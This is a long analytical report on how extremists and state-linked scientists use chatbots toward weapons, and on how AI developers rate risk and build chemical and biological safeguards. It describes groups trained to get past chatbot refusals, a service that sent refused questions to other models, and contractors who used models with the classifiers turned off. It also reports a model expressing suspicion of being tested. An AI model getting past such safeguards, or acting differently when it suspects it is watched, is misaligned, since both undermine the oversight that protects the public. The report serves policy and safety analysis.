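Testers who pose as terrorists can learn what a chatbot will tell them, but not whether real extremists ask for such help or what they do with it. Until recently there was little evidence about either. In July 2025 Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, called the threat from generative AI "purely theoretical" without more evidence of its use, according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*. Hall thought the gains might be gradual and would probably matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups. Two months later, in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) still described adoption as relatively slow and noted that it was hard to tell what difference AI had made in known attacks.

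Since then, researchers have documented an organised group that routinely uses chatbots, and two AI companies' records have provided evidence about individual users. This evidence includes no confirmed case of an extremist acquiring a chemical or biological weapon with AI's help.

### Boko Haram's AI units

In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in the north-east of the country, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from the movement's two main factions, which are rivals, and one of which, Islamic State West Africa Province, is aligned with Islamic State.

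Former members said that both factions had set up specialist AI units behind the front line. The units asked chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained other users. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves, so they passed questions up to a commander or a member of the unit.

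Much of the expertise came from abroad. Former members of the Islamic State faction said foreign operatives led repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers provided laptops, taught commanders how to question a chatbot and get past its refusals, and helped when a system would not answer. The rival faction said different jihadist contacts had trained it.

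The units used AI before, during and after attacks. They identified captured military equipment, repaired weapons, planned operations and reviewed what had gone wrong. Former members said AI had helped them build more powerful bombs. One recalled sending 200 fighters on an attack in which 60 died, and said the group had learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made sense.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

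Juelich told reporters that it is generally hard to get people to talk about this subject, and that she had been working on the case for almost a decade (Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026)). According to ADF Magazine, she interviewed mid-level commanders and technical specialists. They were most likely to know how an AI unit worked, but their accounts can't show how common AI use was among all fighters. The sample also leaves out anyone still in the group, and people who had tried a chatbot and found it useless may have had less reason to come forward.

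Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 people, an average of about two each. Repeated interviews let her check whether someone's story stayed the same, but they didn't add witnesses. Several people may have described the same training session. The agreement between the two factions is more persuasive, because rivals with different foreign contacts had little opportunity to coordinate their stories.

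Press accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees left the group in 2024, which matters more than the interview dates. If so, most of what they saw for themselves involved models that are now at least two years old, and they could only have heard about any training in 2025 from others. The study would then be good evidence that the group could organise its use of AI, but would reveal little about what it could do with today's models.

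Juelich did not measure uplift, and she does not claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI. Boko Haram had been building bombs for more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared, and it had long gained weapons skills through the same jihadist contacts that later brought AI training. Bigger explosions could have come from practice, visiting trainers or a chatbot, and a fighter who saw only the result might credit the chatbot because it was newest. A commander who lost 60 people in one attack might also decide to send fewer next time without any advice from AI.

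Commanders received training at different times, so a researcher with good records of the group's attacks could compare those trained early with those trained later. If the commanders trained early improved first, that would be better evidence of uplift than anyone's recollection. But the movement may have chosen its best commanders to train first, and they might have improved faster even without the training.

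### What the study shows about networks

Miotto forecast in 2024 that language models might make lone actors less dependent on middlemen. In Nigeria, however, middlemen brought the language models, along with equipment, money and instruction, and former members went back to them when a chatbot refused to help. AI may still have replaced some human experts inside the group, but it gave the factions another reason to stay in touch with outsiders.

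Hall's expectation that lone attackers would benefit most also looks doubtful, because group members can teach each other how to use a chatbot well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt to get past a refusal has an independent 1% chance of success. One person making ten attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. A unit of 20 people making ten attempts each has about an 87% chance, and anyone who succeeds can share the method with the rest. Juelich therefore wants developers to test their safeguards against trained groups that share methods and keep trying. Her study did not examine whether the methods she heard about would work on the latest models.

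Extremists can also learn from one another informally, without a commander or a training camp. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* cites Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, of the counter-extremism organisation Moonshot, who observed supporters of Islamic State and right-wing extremists exchanging prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Neves and Klein saw only discussions in channels they could read, and people talk about using AI for an attack far more often than they carry one out.

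In their CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian expected AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Juelich's findings fit this prediction fairly well, though they challenge the idea that groups adopt AI slowly. Boko Haram adopted new software quickly and used it to improve weapons and tactics it already had.

### Interest in mass-casualty weapons

Some former members told Juelich they were open to using mass-casualty weapons. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, Juelich says the group had considered such weapons but its use of AI remains conventional. The press accounts describe no attempt to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon.

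Most groups that consider a chemical or biological weapon go no further, and a former fighter who expresses enthusiasm in an interview may have had no say in what the group did. Still, Boko Haram shares some features with the past groups that got furthest. It operates in areas outside the government's control, and one faction has links to Islamic State, which made and used mustard agent. It now also has staff whose job is to ask chatbots technical questions. If its leaders decided to pursue a chemical weapon, they would already have an AI unit, but they would still need materials, equipment and people with practical skill.

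### Counting attacks that involved AI

Tech Against Terrorism counted 30 terrorist cases involving AI, with a combined death toll of more than 70, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). The non-profit published this count in July 2026 with the first edition of its benchmark. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, counted 12 incidents involving 15 people up to September. This count was less than half as high even though it ended about two months later, so the two organisations must have used different sources or different rules about what to include.

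Most incidents in the smaller count seem to involve one person acting alone. The count covers 15 people and 12 incidents, so at least nine incidents involved only one person, assuming that each involved at least one and nobody appeared twice. But the count is a poor guide to whether groups or individuals use AI more, because an incident enters such a count when investigators find evidence of AI use and make it public. That is easier with one suspect's phone than with an armed movement in rural Nigeria. Years of activity by Boko Haram's AI units might never appear as a separate incident.

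The larger count's total of 70 deaths includes all those from a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi, which killed at least a dozen people in November 2025. Tech Against Terrorism links the plot to a cell aligned with al-Qaeda, whose "in-house engineer" had researched explosives with ChatGPT and YouTube. The cell therefore had a technical specialist and free videos as well as a chatbot, and nobody has shown how many of the victims would have survived if ChatGPT had not existed.

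Such counts will also become less informative as chatbots become more common. If half of all adults used one regularly, investigators would expect to find a chatbot on the phones of about half of plotters, even if it had helped none of them. A useful count would have to record what each plotter learned from AI, whether the information was correct and whether the plotter used it.

### Court cases

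There appears to be no public case in which a court has convicted someone of a chemical or biological plot and found that AI helped. The better-known criminal cases involve conventional attacks, and AI's role in them is often still only alleged. In May 2026 police arrested a 27-year-old Tunisian man on suspicion of planning an attack in Paris, with a museum and a Jewish site as possible targets. According to NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs*, investigators believe he used AI to prepare.

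In 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. By prosecutors' account, he had asked an AI chat program about explosives and got some information from it, and his explosive material came from another man who shared his outlook. Prosecutors charged that man with supplying it, but he died in custody before trial, so no court tested the evidence.

The lack of convictions for chemical or biological plots involving AI is weak evidence of safety. Trials can take years, and prosecutors can convict a defendant of making a poison without proving that he used AI. They may leave out the chat records if other evidence is simpler. Police may also miss AI use if a plotter deletes the conversations or runs a model on his own computer. But prosecutors who had a suspect's chat history would have good reason to use it as evidence of intent. If AI had already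 led to many chemical or biological plots, at least a few cases would probably have become public.

### ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and pathogens

AI companies can see requests that never lead to a crime. On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make and use biological weapons and poisons. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) says that such questions surged after OpenAI upgraded the chatbot in the summer of 2025.

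Some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees said a high-school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI had internally rated GPT-5 high-risk that summer because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but the company lowered the model's risk rating in the autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could hinder health researchers.

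OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry also describes the chatbots' answers as verified and accurate, but its text is partly AI-generated and its summary does not name anyone who verified them.

These reports show that people asked and that safeguards sometimes failed. They are much weaker evidence of danger, because the number of harmful answers and the users' reasons for asking are not public. People ask about poisons out of curiosity, to research a novel, to test the chatbot or because they are afraid of being poisoned. If, for example, 500 people had asked and only one in 100 had meant to hurt someone, OpenAI would have suspended 495 people who meant no harm, but the other five would be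 a serious matter for the police.

A student may understand a written guide and still fail to carry it out. The Active Site trial suggests this for laboratory work with models from the same summer. But a crude poison may take far less skill than the virus in that trial. The Cologne plotters produced ricin in 2018 with online tutorials and no chatbot. For such poisons, AI may mainly save time and reduce mistakes, and its effect on how many people try could matter more than its effect on their chance of success.

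The sample of hundreds of users also excludes anyone OpenAI failed to notice, as well as users of other companies' chatbots and of open-weight models. Someone who openly asks for a weapon is easier to detect than someone who asks a series of technical questions without stating a purpose, so the people in the sample may be less careful than those who would be hardest to stop. NDTV reports that Byman told reporters terrorist groups switch between several platforms, so even a company with excellent monitoring may see only part of what a group is doing.

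### Five biological cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In five of them, scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes that no private company had published such evidence before.

All five cases involved working scientists, and four had some connection to a state. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and it does not present any of the cases as an extremist plot. It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

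| Subject of the research | Setting | What Claude did | Effect of Anthropic's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful | Military research institute | Later helped edit research documents | Blocked the original request for help with a grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Credible research institution | Helped plan studies and analyse data | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
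| How poxviruses resist the immune system | State-associated laboratory | Drafted a whole grant application | Did not block it |
| Molecules from animal venoms | State-supported programme | Helped build a catalogue and design software | Mostly did not block it |
| Redesigned toxins | National research programme | Helped with computer design and progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

The scientists had plausible peaceful reasons for this work. Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals can help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early. The poxvirus application was meant to weaken a virus, and the venom project was a search for painkillers and antidepressants. The same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous or design a more harmful toxin.

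Some details made Anthropic more suspicious. The application for the first project presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports. A state hiding a weapons programme might do both, but civilians also work in military laboratories, and scientists keep details vague to protect unpublished results. Users in several cases also hid their locations. This is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it appears, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in their countries, so anyone there who wanted to use it for any purpose had a reason to hide.

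### What these scientists could have done without Claude

The researchers already had scientific training, and several had access to specialised laboratories. Claude mostly helped them work faster. It drafted the poxvirus application, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans, in about an hour. A scientist could probably have written it without AI, but it might have taken weeks.

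In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave limited help, mostly clerical assistance with data analysis and study design. Filters on stronger models blocked the subject, so the researcher had to use Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5. This suggests that the filters reduced uplift without stopping the work. It also shows that people with serious scientific projects find even Anthropic's weaker models useful. Anthropic designed the safeguards on its older models mainly to stop novices, and this researcher was a trained virologist.

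The first case suggests limits to what one company can achieve alone. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the service that the researchers were using, but the service's operator regained access within days. The service could also send questions that Claude refused to another company's model, so users might still get an answer.

Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists are using Claude for dual-use research, but not that a biological attack made easier by Claude is imminent. The cases don't support a stronger conclusion. Without Claude, the same people would probably have continued the research more slowly.

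### Who is missing from Anthropic's cases

Extremists may have asked Claude about biological weapons even though none appear in the five cases. Anthropic says it chose notable and unusual cases, not typical ones, and it chose to focus its biological section on users whose requests looked plausibly innocent. It expects its safeguards to block people who openly state a harmful purpose and says it would report them to the authorities. An extremist who did this would probably not appear among the five cases, even if Anthropic had caught them.

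Anthropic was also more likely to find some users than others. It bans accounts from countries where it doesn't offer Claude, and in the last two cases that was the reason for the ban. Anthropic might never have investigated a scientist doing the same research at a university in a supported country. In a separate search covering 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Without a similar search of other users, nobody can tell whether dual-use research is more common in those countries or easier for Anthropic to notice there.

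Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic's reading of conversations it has not published. The company has good reasons not to publish them: naming the scientists could put them at risk, and the technical details could help others. But a scientist might explain the same conversation differently, and readers cannot compare the two accounts.

The five people involved were all scientists, which may be the most relevant point for understanding extremist groups, because Binder found that the rare criminal cases involving sophisticated biological work all depended on insiders. None of the five is known to have had contact with an extremist group. If one did, their conversations with a chatbot might look much like these.

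### Using AI in place of engineers

Anthropic also describes six cases involving conventional weapons. In one, a group in northern Yemen working on guided rockets and missiles used Claude in place of human software engineers. The members ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing software, another doing research and a third checking the software.

This is some of the most direct field evidence on whether AI can replace a recruit. The group did not have to find and trust several programmers, at least for part of the project. But its members already had weapons hardware and expertise, so AI filled a gap in a working team. The task also suited AI especially well, because software can be written and tested on a computer.

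The group test-fired a rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Its members returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they deployed a working weapon, though it could see only part of the programme and had blocked many of their requests. A team making a chemical weapon could ask a chatbot similar questions after a failure, but it could not have several copies of a model do the laboratory work.

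### A procurement case made of ordinary requests

In another conventional case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. European trade controls restricted direct supply of these goods. Claude helped find suppliers, draft letters and prepare official purchasing documents. Together with tools that operated a web browser, it also compared prices and kept records for orders of around 40 items each.

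Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to detect because each request looks mundane by itself. Companies ask for quotations and look up suppliers every day, so a filter that checks one message at a time could approve every step. Only the whole record, which included briefings that openly discussed avoiding the controls, showed what the manager was doing.

It would also be hard to detect an extremist using AI to obtain a weapon from other people. Filters can often recognise the technical terms in a request for a dangerous laboratory procedure, but a letter to a possible supplier doesn't have to mention a weapon at all.

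However, the manager had advantages that few extremists have. He or she worked for an established organisation with money and customers, and was buying goods that companies sell legally to other buyers. Without Claude, a few clerks could have done much of the work more slowly. The case shows that AI can make purchasing more efficient for someone who already has a business to buy through, but not that it can find a seller for something nobody sells openly or persuade a criminal to trust a stranger.

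## How developers reach a decision

Developers have to decide how to release a model before they know how people will use it, and their evidence often supports more than one choice. Anthropic had to make such a decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic then gave each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), which determined the safeguards it needed. ASL-2 was the ordinary level. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's parameters, or weights. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer chose the level. The policy required ASL-3 if testing could not rule out the need for it.

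In the planning trial, the uplift from Opus 4 was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times. A developer that relied on this result alone could have released the model with ordinary safeguards. But Deloitte's experts had found substantially more risk in some parts of the pathway, and Anthropic also considered its virology and laboratory tests. It was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3. Anthropic could still rule out that need for Sonnet 4, a weaker model, which it released at ASL-2.

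Anthropic called the decision on Opus 4 precautionary because it had not shown that the model was dangerous. Such caution can be right even when danger is unlikely. If leaving the safeguards off a dangerous model would do ten times as much harm as putting them on a harmless one, adding them is the better choice whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 9%.

Since that decision, Anthropic has required ASL-3 safeguards for every model whose general abilities match or exceed those of Opus 4, and it uses automated tests to make the comparison. It reserves the expensive planning trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter safeguards. This is an efficient way to choose between two levels of protection, but it leaves Anthropic with no trial results for its strongest models, so it knows least about how much those models would help a real attacker.

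### The safeguards

Anthropic trains all its models to refuse requests for help with these weapons. Its stronger models also have classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content in real time. Anthropic can also close users' accounts. In its September 2026 report on misuse, it says it also shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies "where appropriate" (Anthropic, 2026).

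Some scientists need answers that the classifiers would block, so Anthropic exempts users it has vetted. In February 2026 one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. A separate version for US government users with security clearances also runs without the classifiers. Since November 2025 Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who need them, not to the whole organisation. That change is sensible because insiders have played a part in past cases.

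Anthropic pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for a new method that defeats the classifiers across a wide range of questions. More than 100 people take part in a typical month. As of February, Anthropic knew of no such method made public since May 2025, but fixing the weaknesses that researchers reported privately had taken longer than it hoped. It had earlier predicted that an effective public method would exist on at most one day in every five to ten. Over a six-month project, that could still mean 18 to 36 days, so Anthropic's argument also relied on such methods making the model's answers worse.

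The argument also depends on attackers wanting the kinds of help that Anthropic's refusals target. This assumption is reasonable for an attacker who needs laboratory advice, but more doubtful for one who wants to obtain a weapon from other people, because that attacker's requests may look as routine as those of the Moscow procurement manager.

In February Anthropic said it had made checking past conversations a lower priority because the results had not been useful enough to act on. Its newest models have safeguards that look for patterns of misuse across several requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It is not public whether these safeguards look for attempts to acquire a weapon from others or only for scientific work.

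### A rating and its correction

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated its contribution to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic was highly uncertain, but thought its ASL-3 models might already meet the CB-1 threshold, which covers significant help to people with basic training. The low rating therefore depended as much on the safeguards as on the models' limits.

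Those safeguards had a large gap, because from May 2025 to April 2026 the biological classifiers did not run on conversations in which outside contractors tested and rated the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in its second risk report, in August. About 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Many of the firms that hired them vetted people too poorly to stop even an attacker of the CB-1 kind. In February, Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms a source of risk.

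Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 conversations. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found a few conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

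This search is better evidence against widespread misuse than against misuse by one careful person. Conversations from such exercises are designed to look like misuse, so a malicious contractor's questions would not stand out among them. If 19 of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about a fifth of the time. The search also depended on Sonnet 5 to identify dangerous conversations.

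Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the danger in practice, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", because the discovery made it more likely that other gaps exist. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the new rating as "low but not negligible". Separately, in April, a few contractors gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and could use it without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and ended the access within 90 minutes.

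Tests of a model's abilities cannot detect either failure, because both involve the people and systems around the model. The failures also suggest that a rating based on safeguards should come with evidence that the safeguards are running everywhere.

### The findings for Anthropic's 2026 models

Anthropic has become more certain over the year that its models can help with known weapons. *CB Threat Models*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's documents, reports that the company thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold because it could give specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time. Anthropic still rated the overall risk as very low but not negligible.

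This combination is possible because Anthropic changed its policy in February. As hugobowne notes in *Section 2*, the new version puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk, including the effect of safeguards. The table shows how the findings changed.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Might meet the threshold | Does not meet it |
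| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Probably meets it | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Meets it | Does not meet it |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | Treated as meeting it | Does not meet it |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | Treated as meeting it | |

Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5, which is cheaper than the Mythos series, the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. So the ability that led to the difficult decision over Opus 4 has spread to Anthropic's mid-range products.

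Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards for biology, while Claude Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions. The newest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, the older Claude Opus 5 answers instead. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme for the life sciences.

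Help Net Security also reports that both new versions generated text expressing suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes the new versions' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### A higher bar for novel weapons

Anthropic's findings on novel weapons, which the table omits, also changed. In February it judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to a well-resourced team working on a novel weapon. In August, according to The Next Web, it said its models might give such teams significant uplift but still did not meet CB-2.

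Between these two statements, Anthropic changed the test for CB-2 from whether a model gives such a team significant help to whether it can substitute for rare expertise. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic regards the new wording as a clarification and not a change of substance. But a model could clearly give a team significant help, which seems to have been enough to meet the old threshold, without substituting for rare expertise.

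In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) accepts AI standing in for experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and thinks this defeats the purpose of agreeing in advance how to respond to a result. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but doesn't quite meet the threshold as written. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions.

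Anthropic's best defence is that it has not used the finding to avoid safeguards. The AI news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic introduced protections for both thresholds with Mythos 5, although it found that the model met only CB-1. The site argues that current frameworks are biased towards finding that a model has not crossed a threshold, because the evidence is hard to gather, and it suggests intermediate warning levels. For Opus 4, Anthropic dealt with the same uncertainty by requiring safeguards unless it could show they were unnecessary. It is less clear that Anthropic took this approach in its finding on CB-2.

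Independent reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 in September agreed that it probably does not reach CB-2, but were much less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. The conclusion depended mainly on the judgement of specialists who questioned the model. There may have been fewer than ten of them, and only three assessed its help with chemical weapons. With so few experts, one person's opinion can change the finding. The reviewers also noted that Anthropic had added no new automated test for CB-2 since May, although its models had improved.

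The reviewers suspected that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, had underestimated the model's ability. People could spend two or three hours on the task, while the model had a computing allowance worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. At the wages the reviewers quote, $150 to $250 an hour, the people's time alone would have cost six to 15 times as much as the model's allowance. A larger allowance might not have raised the score much, but Anthropic could find out cheaply by running the test again with one.

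Their main complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, though it had let outsiders examine a similar version for other risks. They proposed that an outside assessor at least see the unpublished evidence and be free to publish conclusions about it. Secrecy is a fair reason to withhold such evidence from the public, but not from a trusted assessor. Anthropic's own specialists may well be right about Mythos 5.1, but the same method could be too slow and too subjective for a model much closer to the threshold.

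### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision in July 2025, two months after Anthropic's. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It has given the same rating to later flagship models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them.

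Google DeepMind uses a form of the early warning that gentic.news recommends. It sets an alert level below each of its thresholds, so that a model triggers the alert before it becomes dangerous. In August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and released it with additional safeguards. The method works only if the gap between alert and threshold is larger than the improvement from one model to the next. Google also looks for misuse after release. According to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026), Google reported in September that someone had tried to get a complete guide to making biological weapons from its Gemini model.

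Developers of open-weight models have a harder decision, because testing the ordinary version gives little information about what users could turn it into. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, as a determined attacker might. That version did not reach the High threshold, and OpenAI released the model. The result applies only to the training methods OpenAI tried, and users can go on improving a released model for years.

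In February 2025, Meta, long the leading Western developer of open-weight models, published a framework for judging models by whether they would help someone carry out a specific catastrophic scenario. The table sets out the four companies' procedures.

| Developer | Who decides | Evidence that counts | What a positive finding triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Automated tests, expert questioning and sometimes trials | For CB-1, safeguards that are hard to get around reliably, and protection against theft |
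| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Automated tests, then deeper study where needed | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | Early-warning tests with an alert level | A written safety case that a governance body must accept before general release |
| Meta, 2025 framework | Senior leaders | Whether the model adds to what an attacker could already do in a set scenario | At its high level, no release; at its critical level, a halt to development |

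In every case, the company that built the model makes the final decision. Meta's response to a high-risk finding looks the strictest because it rules out release, while OpenAI would allow release with safeguards. The difference comes from how the model is distributed. A company that gives a model away cannot rely on classifiers or account bans, so withholding the model is its only strong safeguard. Meta reserves its most serious finding, critical risk, for a model that would uniquely enable an attack. If another available model could do the same, Meta's model might not count as critical, however much it helped.

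### Marginal and industry-wide risk

Meta's standard measures marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to the risk from all the others. Anthropic also assesses industry-wide risk, the risk if all developers had models and practices like its own, which can differ greatly from marginal risk.

Suppose that five developers offer equally capable models, that an attacker tries all of them, and that each company's safeguards have an independent 10% chance of failing. The attacker has about a 41% chance of getting help from at least one model. If one company withdrew its model, that chance would fall to about 34%, so each company could truthfully report that it adds less than seven percentage points to the risk. Those five contributions add up to only about 33 points, so the companies' reports would leave out about eight points of the total risk.

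If a sixth company then released an equally capable model with no safeguards, the attacker would always get help. The other five companies' models would add no further risk, so on marginal risk alone, all five could drop their safeguards. Once they did, the sixth company could use the same argument to defend its release.

Under its framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. For gpt-oss, OpenAI compared a specially trained version of the model with existing open-weight models and found only a small increase in biological ability. That finding supports releasing one model, but small increases across several releases could still add up.

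Marginal risk is still the right measure for some questions. Withholding a model adds little safety if attackers can use an equivalent one, and it denies everyone else the benefits. But the choice of comparison matters, because other companies may be about to improve their safeguards, or may be waiting to see what this developer does.

In February, Anthropic believed that its "very low but not negligible" rating was correct on both measures. Its industry-wide measure assumes that every company behaves like Anthropic, but some developers have published no tests for these weapons, and others release models that users can alter freely. So neither measure estimates the risk that the public faces from all AI systems together.

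### Companies that assess themselves

Anthropic argues that developing and releasing its models benefits society on balance, partly because it can then show other companies how to reduce risk. The same company sells the models, measures their danger and judges whether the benefits outweigh it, so it may resolve doubts in its own favor even if it is honest.

Outside reviewers have disagreed with a developer's conclusions after seeing the same evidence. Anthropic shared unpublished material with METR, which reviewed the part of the February report on AI systems automating research (METR, 2026). METR criticised the rigour of the argument and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. The review shows that an outsider with access can find weaknesses that the company's own reviewers accepted, though it doesn't imply that the section on weapons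 was wrong.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can now request an external review of the risk reports. It did not request one for the August report, and thezvi thinks it should for the next. Anthropic had a Claude model review that report's section on misaligned AI and published the model's criticisms. This may catch omissions with little effort, but it does not replace review by an independent person.

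Critics would know less without these reports. Outsiders learned about the contractor gap because Anthropic searched for it, described it and lowered its own earlier verdict. thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first, but the second one slightly reassured him, since he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and did not expect the company to disclose them all. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. A company that looks hard for problems can appear more dangerous than one that doesn't, and a regulator that punished disclosure would add to that disadvantage.

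Anthropic's incentives were different in October, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Companies include warnings in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have reason not to play down a risk. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the filing, in which Anthropic stated that its most capable models had already demonstrated abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people seeking chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards were imperfect and could fail. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that recent models meet CB-1, but it is blunter than describing the risk as "low", because the filing warns investors about what could go wrong and the risk report tries to estimate how likely that is.

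### The cost to legitimate science

Safeguards also block people who mean no harm, and this is hard to avoid because attackers are so rare. Suppose one in 100,000 biology conversations is malicious, and a classifier blocks 95% of those and 1% of the innocent ones. Among ten million conversations, it would block 95 of the 100 malicious ones and about 100,000 innocent ones, so more than 99.9% of the blocked conversations would be innocent.

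Anthropic has loosened its biology safeguards at least twice in response to such problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In early tests in November, Fable 5.2 produced about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic said the newer safeguards were as robust as the earlier ones.

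That is plausible, because a classifier can become better at telling dangerous questions from ordinary ones. In the invented example, an 85% reduction would spare 85,000 innocent users and let through no extra attackers if all the removed blocks were mistakes. But a weaker classifier would also block less, so the number of blocks alone can't show whether the removed blocks were mistakes. The claim therefore depends on tests with dangerous questions, which outsiders would need to see or repeat to check it.

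The safeguards still hinder researchers in virology and toxicology the most. These researchers work on the diseases and poisons that the safeguards are meant to protect people from, and delaying a vaccine can also lead to deaths. Developers can exempt researchers they have vetted, but vetting suits a large company with a legal department much better than a student or a small laboratory in a poor country, who may find it difficult to prove who they are and why they need an answer. Each additional exemption also adds someone a criminal network could bribe or recruit. Anthropic expects to grant more exemptions and accepts that it will have to keep improving its vetting.

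### What the law requires

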